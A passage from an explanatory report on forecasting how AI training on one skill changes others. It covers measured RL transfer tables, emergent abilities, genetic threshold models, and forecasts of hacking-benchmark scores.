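How useful these correlations are for forecasting depends on why the general component exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of these abilities.

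In the deep world, a safety team can easily forecast side effects but will struggle to prevent them, because any training that improves a model's mathematics also improves its hacking, by an amount that the model's index score predicts. In the contingent world, a developer who never trains on hacking should see little improvement in it. Past correlations would then lead a safety team to overestimate the hacking ability of a model trained only on mathematics, and to underestimate that of a model whose developer had worked hard on hacking.

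AI has resembled each world at different times. Early language models, trained only to predict internet text, outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks, as one would expect in the deep world. But AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries. They would have less reason to do so if one ability were enough, though they might buy these tasks even if the resulting skills transferred well.

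Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for. If scores on that test still followed the general component, developers' separate efforts could not explain the correlation. But outsiders rarely know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that no developer has trained for the test. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which could make skills look more separate than they are.

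A direct experiment, like a breeder's selection lines, would start with several copies of one model, train each on a different skill with the same amount of computation, and give a control copy the same amount of unrelated training. Testing every copy on every skill would show how training on one skill changed that skill (the direct response) and the others (the correlated responses). If the correlations between skills were purely deep, training on any skill would raise all the scores, whereas if they were purely contingent, each copy would improve only on the skill it practised. If the gains spread unevenly, the experimenter could check whether they were largest for the pairs of skills with the highest across-model correlations. That would show whether benchmark scores across models can be used to predict side effects without running such an experiment.

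Fine-tuning alone might mislead, because a deep ability could exist but grow only during pretraining. A short fine-tuning run on algebra would then leave chemistry scores unchanged, just as it would if no such ability existed. The experimenter would also need to pretrain models of equal size on different mixtures of data, then compare two that had equal general ability but had seen very different amounts of code. If the one that had seen much less code programmed almost as well as the other, that would favour the deep explanation. If it programmed far worse, the contingent explanation would be more likely, at least for programming.

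## Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and puzzles: measured transfer between skills

Researchers have run several versions of the breeder's selection experiment on language models, training each copy of a model on a different subject. The most complete version is in *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The study trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each subject. The science problems were multiple-choice questions. In the logic problems, the model had to work out which characters were knights, who always tell the truth, and which were knaves, who always lie. The puzzles were of 36 other types.

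Each copy trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RL method for language models. The model writes eight answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer is

A = (r − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Copies trained on equal numbers of problems can therefore receive different amounts of effective training.

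The table gives each copy's gain in percentage points between the first and last steps of training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

All twelve side effects are positive, but their size depends heavily on the subject tested. The mathematics score rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, and knights-and-knaves problems raised it almost as much as mathematics problems did. Logic and puzzle scores mostly improved only with training on the same subject. The logic score rose from 21 to 98 percent in the copy trained on logic but reached at most 33 percent in the others. The puzzle score reached 29 percent in the copy trained on puzzles and at most 6 percent in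 the others. Mathematics therefore looks like a skill from the "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives many scores, while logic and puzzles look more like skills from the "contingent" world.

Small differences in the table mean little. The published configuration lists only one random seed, so the results don't directly show how much scores vary between runs. At the first step, when the four copies were still nearly identical, their mathematics scores already ranged from 36.4 to 41.8 percent.

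### Could one symmetric matrix produce these gains?

Dividing each side effect by the gain in the subject that the copy trained on gives the spillover per point of direct gain.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Science | 0.76 | – | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Logic | 0.32 | 0.17 | – | 0.04 |
| Puzzles | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.48 | – |

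Each point gained in science came with 0.76 points in mathematics, while each point gained in mathematics came with only 0.35 points in science. The two ratios can differ even if the matrix of gradient overlaps is symmetric, because they divide the same overlap by different direct responses. For any single pair of subjects, such a matrix allows any two ratios with the same sign and a product of at most 1.

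Breeders use that product to estimate the squared genetic correlation. For mathematics and science, the product is 0.35 × 0.76 = 0.27, which gives a correlation of 0.52. The other five pairs have correlations between 0.15 and 0.33.

The matrix is more restrictive for three subjects at a time. Let D_XY be the change in Y after training on X, which the matrix equation says is G_XY β_X. Going round mathematics (M), science (S) and logic (L) in one direction gives

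D_MS × D_SL × D_LM = G_MS G_SL G_LM × β_M β_S β_L

Going round in the other direction gives the same product, because G_MS equals G_SM and the same holds for the other pairs. Differences in the amount of training and in the units of the tests cancel out, since each subject appears once as the trained subject and once as the tested one.

The measured products are 8.95 × 3.63 × 24.2 = 786 in one direction and 9.01 × 13.38 × 20.8 = 2,508 in the other, a factor of 3.2 apart. For the other three groups of subjects, the factors are 1.7, 2.1 and 3.9. Random error could produce a factor of 3.2 if all six gains were off by about a fifth in the directions that widened the gap. That is possible with one run per subject, but a single symmetric matrix that stayed fixed throughout training probably did not produce this table. The matrix may still have been symmetric at each step but changed differently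 in each copy.

Side effects with opposite signs would be stronger evidence against symmetry. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports such a case for mathematics and SQL, a database query language. The researchers trained models on one subject and calculated a guaranteed minimum for their accuracy on others. Training on mathematics raised the minimum for SQL, but training on SQL lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4.0 points. However, the minimum can fall without the model's actual accuracy falling.

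### The effect of training order

A fixed matrix predicts that the order of training makes no difference, because the total change is the sum of the changes from each subject.

*When Domains Interact* tests this by training models on two subjects in succession. In the table, the first number in each cell is the effect of training on the other subject afterwards, and the second is the effect of training on it beforehand. Both are percentage-point differences from a model trained only on the subject tested.

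| Subject tested | Mathematics after / before | Science after / before | Logic after / before | Puzzles after / before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | +0.5 / −5.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −4.0 / −3.1 |
| Science | −12.9 / +2.5 | – | −0.8 / −0.2 | −0.8 / +0.7 |
| Logic | −2.1 / −0.3 | −5.1 / −7.6 | – | 0.0 / −1.1 |
| Puzzles | −0.5 / −1.7 | −1.1 / +1.7 | +0.3 / +0.1 | – |

A model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3 percent in mathematics and 40.8 percent in science. A second model, trained in the reverse order, scored 77.8 and 25.4 percent. Mathematics training lowered the second model's science score by a third, even though it had raised the science score of a fresh copy by 9 points and the two subjects have the highest correlation of any pair.

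Every side effect in the single-subject experiment was positive, but 16 of the 24 in this table are negative. Diminishing returns could explain small gains from adding a second subject, but not losses.

The researchers also trained models on two sets of three subjects, in every possible order. The final science score was between 35.9 and 39.4 percent in all six sequences with mathematics before science, and between 26.3 and 32.4 percent in all six with science before mathematics. Mathematics scores were also higher when mathematics came before science, at 80.5 to 84.0 percent compared with 77.0 to 79.7 percent. Several sequences begin with the same stages, so they are not fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain why the ranges don't overlap for either subject.

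Scores in mathematics and logic both ended higher when the subject was trained first than when it was trained last, so the models did not simply forget what they had learned first. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 69 percent, compared with 56 percent for the reverse order. Mixing the three subjects throughout training gave an average of 72 percent, and the logic score of 95 percent was higher than after training on logic alone.

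Training order mattered less in the six-domain experiment in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, by Yang and colleagues. Training on mathematics before the other subjects raised average scores by only 0.2 and 0.5 points over a random mixture in the two models tested. They did not try mathematics last, the order that harmed science in the four-subject experiment.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives where order effects come from. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on two datasets, and H_A and H_B the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how those gradients change as the parameters move. After a step on A, the gradient of B is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Subtracting the result of training on B and then A from the result of training on A and then B leaves

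θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, with g_A = 1, H_A = 0, g_B = 2, H_B = 3 and η = 0.1. If A comes first, the parameter falls by 0.1 and then by 0.1 × (2 − 0.3) = 0.17, for a total of 0.27. If B comes first, it falls by 0.2 and then 0.1, for a total of 0.30. The difference is 0.03, which matches the formula.

Multiplying this difference by the gradient of the loss on a third dataset predicts which order is better for that dataset. Sweeney tested these predictions on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They were correct in 98 percent of 480 cases after one step on each dataset, and in 73 percent after 20 steps. In a larger test on another model, accuracy was 82 percent after 20 steps and 65 percent after 50.

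These forecasts have not been tested on RL like that in *When Domains Interact*, where 15 passes through 5,000 problems in batches of 256 would take about 290 steps. With AdamW, a common version of the Adam algorithm, they were right only 57 percent of the time after 20 steps, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Mathematics and code

In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) report that training on mathematics helps with code more than training on code helps with mathematics. They used RL to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model to pick a correct solution from several candidates, training one copy on mathematics problems and another on programming problems.

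The AllSpark Team's *ROSS* (2026) also includes separate RL runs on mathematics and code, using a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team then added a supervised stage that retrained each model on the useful parts of successful answers it had written earlier in training. The table compares each model's scores with its scores before training.

| Experiment | Mathematics training: gain in mathematics | Mathematics training: gain in code | Code training: gain in code | Code training: gain in mathematics |
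|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues | 13.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| *ROSS*, after RL | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| *ROSS*, after relearning | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

In the first experiment, whether mathematics or code training transfers more depends on the measure. Mathematics training transfers more relative to training on the target skill directly. It produced 82 percent as much improvement in code as code training did, while code training produced 34 percent as much improvement in mathematics as mathematics training did. But code training transfers more in absolute points, adding 4.7 to mathematics, while mathematics training added 1.7 to code. Code training also transfers more per point gained in the trained skill, at 2.2 points compared with 0.12.

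Developers need the first measure to judge whether mathematics training can replace code training, and the change in points to predict how far an unintended skill will rise.

In *ROSS*, spillover after RL was nearly equal in both directions. Training on mathematics raised code scores by 0.63 points for each point gained in mathematics, and training on code raised mathematics scores by 0.58 points for each point gained in code. The supervised stage was asymmetric. Relearning from mathematics answers added 1.8 points in mathematics and 3.0 in code, so the side effect was larger than the intended gain, while relearning from programming answers added 2.1 points in code and only 0.8 in mathematics. A symmetric matrix allows all of these results, because the two spillover ratios in each stage have the same sign and their product is below 1.

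### RL compared with supervised fine-tuning

Training on the same subject can have opposite side effects depending on the method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. The RL copy learned from its own attempts, while the supervised copy learned to reproduce a larger model's correct solutions. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks.

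| Type of test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning both greatly improved performance in mathematics. But on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions, RL raised the average score by 7.6 points and supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 24.5 points. A forecaster who knew only that the developer planned to train on mathematics could not have predicted whether scores on these tasks would rise or fall.

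The supervised copy's gain on other reasoning tasks came mainly from one planning benchmark, where its score rose from 10.7 to 68.6 percent. It improved in science but got worse at programming and medical questions, while the RL copy improved on all four benchmarks. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published models and found that those trained with RL consistently transferred better. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

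Huan and colleagues suggest that RL transfers better because it changes the model less. The RL copy's choice of words stayed much closer to the original model's, and its internal activity moved less on mathematics problems, by 8.5 units compared with 19.2 for the supervised copy. But on tasks needing little reasoning, the two copies moved almost equally far, 36.9 and 38.2 units, so the size of the internal change can't explain why one improved and the other deteriorated.

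The choice of reward can change a side effect of RL even when performance on the trained skill stays the same. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Supervised fine-tuning on counterexamples reduced the share of true theorems that the model recognised as true from 27 percent to zero. The researchers then continued training with RL, using either a reward for complete success only or one that gave partial credit. Both rewards raised the success rate on counterexamples to 50 percent, but recognition of true theorems rose to 65 percent with the first and only 34 percent with the second.

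Some of these changes are in behaviour rather than capability. When Zouak and colleagues asked the supervised model outright whether a theorem was true, it recognised 21 percent of the true ones instead of none. The model had come to produce counterexamples by default, which hid some of its remaining ability.

### Other explanations for the gains

Some apparent transfer may come from learning how to present an answer. In *When Domains Interact*, the untrained model scored only 8 to 11 percent on GPQA, a four-option science test on which guessing would give 25 percent. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a smaller model from the same family scored 24 percent before training. The low starting score probably reflects answers that the scoring program could not read. After mathematics training the score was 20 percent, still below the guessing rate, so the 9-point gain is weak evidence of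 better science. A copy of the model rewarded only for correct formatting would have shown how much of each gain came from formatting.

Scoring rules also affect the measured size of a gain. Zouak and colleagues found that lenient rules for extracting an answer greatly inflated the scores of untrained models, which makes later gains look smaller. *When Domains Interact* reports different final scores for the same single-subject training in its training logs and its separate evaluation. For mathematics, for example, the scores are 66.3 percent in the logs and 82.8 percent in the evaluation.

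Pretraining is another possible source of the pattern. The paper reporting that experiment suggests that the model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, so almost any RL could bring out skills it already had, while logic and puzzles were rarer in its pretraining data. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this view. RL on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RL on mathematics did. If this explanation is right, the mathematics column measures how easily training can draw out an existing skill, and a model with different pretraining could give a very different table.

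Leaked test questions could have a similar effect. The mathematics test dates from 2023, two years before the Qwen3 models, so the models may have been pretrained on its problems. The experiment does not distinguish better reasoning from better recall of those problems.

The choice of tests also affects the spillover ratios. The logic and puzzle tests came from the same collections as the training problems, while the mathematics and science tests came from elsewhere. A model can improve more easily on problems that closely resemble its training data, so the direct gain in logic may be inflated, which would make the spillover per point of direct gain look small.

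Most of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and a few thousand problems per subject, so they provide little evidence about how large the side effects would be in the strongest current models.

### Forecasts made before training

No published study appears to have predicted a full table of transfer between skills before RL training began. The closest attempt, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns supervised fine-tuning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts.

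The researchers first put a few worked solutions from the planned training data into the model's prompt and recorded which 100 features changed most. After supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, 57 of these were also among the 100 features that had changed most. The researchers then put worked examples from another subject into the prompt and forecast a larger side effect if the same 100 features changed more.

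For three models fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, these forecasts had correlations above 0.75 with the size of the measured changes in other subjects. In further tests on one of the models, the correlations were 0.77 for training on code and 0.71 for training on health dialogues. The forecasts covered only the size of a change, not whether scores rose or fell. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers calculated the correlations on subjects chosen because their scores had changed most or least, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

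The method did not carry over to RL. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO, their forecasts correlated poorly with the changes in other subjects. The correlation was strong when they used the features that had actually changed, but a developer can identify those only after training the model.

A developer could instead use measurements from an earlier model. The figures in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* give a correlation of 0.75 across 13 subjects between the score changes in Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B after the same mathematics fine-tuning. The correlation drops to 0.49 without engineering, the subject where scores fell furthest in both models, by 12.0 and 9.8 points.

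The published RL tables agree less well. Mathematics was the easiest subject to improve by training on other subjects in *When Domains Interact*, but the hardest in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In the latter study, training on mathematics helped other subjects most, while in the experiment by Yang and colleagues it helped them least. The studies used different models, tests and measures, so a developer who relied on one study's table could easily misrank the side effects.

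## Abilities that appear suddenly as models improve

Forecasts based on correlations or measured transfer work only when scores vary. If every existing model scores zero on a skill, the score can't correlate with anything, and training on other skills seems to have no side effect on it. The next model may still score 40 percent. Ruan and colleagues tested their forecasts on abilities that appear suddenly in this way, which are called emergent abilities.

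### The dispute over metrics

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). On a set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when performance jumped. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models from three families with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

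"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" describes a test of word meanings on which the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about three times as many parameters, later did better than guessing.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability

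p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is positive and α is negative, so p rises smoothly with size. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the accuracy is about p^L. The same arithmetic applies to a task with ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
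| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column increases steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On a 100-question test, a model that gets half its steps right will score exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of these appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, which give no partial credit.

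Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores stayed flat. But they noted that they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which scores would jump. A forecaster needs to know both how fast an underlying measure such as the loss is improving and what level it must reach before scores rise.

Changing the metric doesn't remove the danger. A computer attack that completes nine of its ten required steps still fails, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety. Forecasters can extrapolate the success rate per step and use it to estimate the success rate for the whole task. This estimate is only approximate, because errors in real tasks are not independent.

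### Threshold traits in genetics

Geneticists have long studied traits that are either present or absent but depend on many genes, such as the leg disorder tibial dyschondroplasia in broiler chickens. The standard model assumes that genes and environment both contribute to a continuous hidden quantity, called liability. An animal has the disorder if its liability exceeds a threshold.

If liability follows a normal distribution, the share of animals with the disorder depends on how far the mean is from the threshold. The share is 2 percent when the mean is two standard deviations below the threshold, 16 percent when it is one below, and 50 percent when it is at the threshold. The first increase of one standard deviation in mean liability therefore adds 14 percentage points, and the second adds 34.

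In the earlier comparison, 1.2 percent of the older broilers and 47.5 percent of the modern ones were affected. If liability varies equally in both strains, their averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart on this scale.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a model's binary ability as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a task's threshold. This definition has the same mathematical form as the genetic liability model, although the comparison is not standard in AI research.

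Breeders cannot measure liability, but they can infer it from how often a disorder occurs among relatives. Suppose disorders X and Y each affect 2.3 percent of a flock and are equally heritable. Among the offspring of birds with X, 6.7 percent have X and 3.6 percent have Y. From a table of the normal distribution, breeders can work out that the offspring's average liability is 0.5 standard deviations closer than the flock's to the threshold for X, and 0.2 closer to the threshold for Y. Choosing parents with X is a form of selection on X, so the first shift is the direct response and the second is the correlated response. Because the heritabilities are equal, the genetic correlation is the second shift divided by the first, 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

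The correlation between having one disorder and having the other understates the correlation between their liabilities. If the liabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and each disorder affects 2.3 percent of animals, the correlation between having the two disorders is only about 0.16.

The method fails when no animal has the disorder. If a breeder examines 1,000 birds and finds no cases, the mean is probably at least 2.7 standard deviations below the threshold, but it could be much farther below. Similarly, a safety team whose models all score zero on a hacking test cannot tell how far below the threshold the models are.

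### Measuring the hidden scale in a model

Developers have an advantage over breeders because they can observe some of the quantities behind an all-or-nothing score, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the DataDecide project, in which such measures made five common benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from models trained with 0.01 percent of the target computation.

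Testers can also give partial credit. Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, divides its tasks into subtasks, so testers can record how far a model gets.

Testers can also let a model try the same task many times. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. PassUntil uses repeated attempts by small models to predict a larger model's chance of solving a task. Repeated testing suits hacking better than laboratory biology, because a program can check whether a break-in worked, while checking a biology result may require an experiment.

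All these measures can fail if they track the wrong thing. A model that always writes its most probable token will keep giving a wrong answer while the right one rises from tenth most probable to second. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how often the right token is among the model's top few choices. Even though this frequency rises smoothly, the chance of getting a whole series of tokens right follows an S-shaped curve.

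Because of the hidden scale, a table of side effects measured in percentage points on a weak model can also lead a developer to badly underestimate them for a stronger one. For example, if training on mathematics moves a model's hacking skill half a standard deviation towards the threshold, its score rises from 2 to 7 percent if it started two standard deviations below the threshold, but from 31 to 50 percent if it started half a standard deviation below.

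### Jumps that survive a continuous metric

Some abilities still appear suddenly when researchers use a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their scores with their pretraining loss. On eight of 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematics problems), models of every size did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct choice, which began to rise sharply at a similar loss.

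Developers can predict pretraining loss well, so linking abilities to loss makes it easier to forecast when they will appear. But Du and colleagues found the loss threshold of 2.2 only after models had passed it, and it applies to their own data and way of dividing text into tokens.

Other jumps occur within a single training run. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. In all models with more than one layer, the benefit of earlier text for predicting later text rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Nats are units of loss based on natural logarithms, and a reduction of 0.1 means that the correct token has become about 10 percent more probable on average. The rise happened when the models formed induction heads, components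 that help continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they help predict "B".

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes. The runs differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. On a repetition task, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied from run to run, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

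The researchers also found a cause of the jump in the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When they imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump on the copy from just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. The earlier copy had therefore lacked a specific mechanism, and a more lenient score would not have revealed steady progress.

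Some tasks require a model of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, regardless of how researchers score its answers.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that sudden jumps in ability can reflect a gradual change in how often training succeeds. They trained hundreds of small models on addition and tested them on numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump when a run landed in the successful cluster.

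They found the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They took a model with half a billion parameters, reset parts of it in 80 random ways, and retrained each version on news articles mixed with exam questions. With 5 percent exam questions, most versions scored near zero. With 10 percent, one cluster stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, all 80 versions scored around 25 percent or higher. The low scorers had not learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so the jump came mostly from learning the exam's format. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

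A group of training runs resembles a flock in which each bird either has a disorder or doesn't, while the share of affected birds changes smoothly. But the standard genetic model assumes that the distribution of liability has a single peak. Two clusters on a continuous measure look more like the effect of one major gene, such as the mini-muscle variant in the running mice, than of many genes with small effects. The forecast for such an ability should be the probability that the next run will have it. Estimating that probability directly would require many training runs, which are too expensive for the largest models.

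### Fine-tuning weaker models to forecast stronger ones

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to use models that still score at chance on a task to predict when stronger models will improve at it. Fine-tuning on the task made the sudden improvement appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more fine-tuning data moved it to weaker models still. Similarly, breeders could detect a tendency to develop ascites by raising birds at high altitude, where the condition is more common than at sea level.

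The researchers described a model's score as a flat line that bends upwards when its pretraining loss, L, falls below a point E:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the bend and A is the slope after it. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

They fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then set D to the small number of examples that a tester puts in the prompt of a model that has not been fine-tuned. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.9, the bend is at a loss of 2.36 for 10,000 examples, 2.13 for 100 and 1.98 for five. The forecast is that a model without fine-tuning, given five examples in its prompt, will start to improve once its loss falls below 1.98.

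Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the real one. They then left out the strongest of the small models to see how early they could have forecast successfully.

| Benchmark | Computation needed for the ability, relative to the strongest model used in the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
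| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times |

OpenAI has forecast improvements in existing abilities across a 1,000-fold increase in computation, so a lead of two to four times is short by comparison.

An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 2 models, all of which scored near zero on a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because that would require a larger model trained on the same data. At the same rate of conversion, 0.1 nats is very roughly a threefold difference in size.

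The method also needs examples of the skill for fine-tuning. If the test succeeds for a dangerous skill, someone with the weaker model's weights and suitable data could already bring out some of the ability. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out a skill that is already there.

### Warning signs during training

Another approach is to watch for an internal component that forms before the ability. Induction depends on a previous-token head, which passes on information about the token just before the current one. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. It tended to appear earlier in runs where the previous-token head formed earlier (rank correlation 0.977), and the head's formation gave a median warning of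 975 steps. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new runs without changing it. Induction appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

The rule failed in other tests. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule worked better across 80 runs with various settings, with the warning coming after about 84 percent of the time the ability took to appear. In another artificial language, previous-token heads were useful for a different reason, and they caused false alarms by forming in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Also requiring early signs of induction removed these false alarms.

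*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports a similar success with larger models. Its formula, fitted to five models from the Pythia family, predicted when induction would appear in six others. The median error was 5 percent, and no forecast was off by more than 25 percent. This was a fairly easy test, because five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on data without duplicates. Howe had found that Pythia models of three sizes acquired induction at the same point in training whether or not the data contained duplicates.

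These forecasts work because researchers already know which component is needed for induction. They are much harder to apply to a skill like hacking, which probably depends on many components.

### Forecasts for dangerous-capability tests

For hacking and similar skills, forecasters mostly extrapolate scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark scores for January 2026 by extending the trend in the best models' ratings on a website where people compare chatbots' answers, then converting those ratings into scores with an S-shaped curve. It made one forecast for models with simple tools and another for models with the best available set-up.

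In a survey, 421 people answered similar questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened.

| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Pimpale and colleagues: simple / best set-up | Median survey forecast | Result at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 55% / 66% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 54% / 87% | 88% | 80.9% |

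Both methods' forecasts were slightly too high for programming, if one uses the forecast for the best set-up, and much too low for hacking. The survey's median forecast for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, was a gain of 1.1 units on the logistic scale that capability indices use, but the actual gain was 2.1. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Hacking ability rose again in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

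Models could already solve a third of the Cybench tasks, so neither forecast involved a jump from zero. The survey's closest case to such a jump was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score was 2 percent, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. But OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24 percent around the time of the survey, so many respondents may have known that scores had begun to rise.

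The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60 percent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 percent for the same rise in autonomy, and 30 percent for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. One event forecast at 30 percent is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but the written explanations show that many respondents considered whether a model could invent a new kind of threat and underestimated how much it could help people with only basic training.

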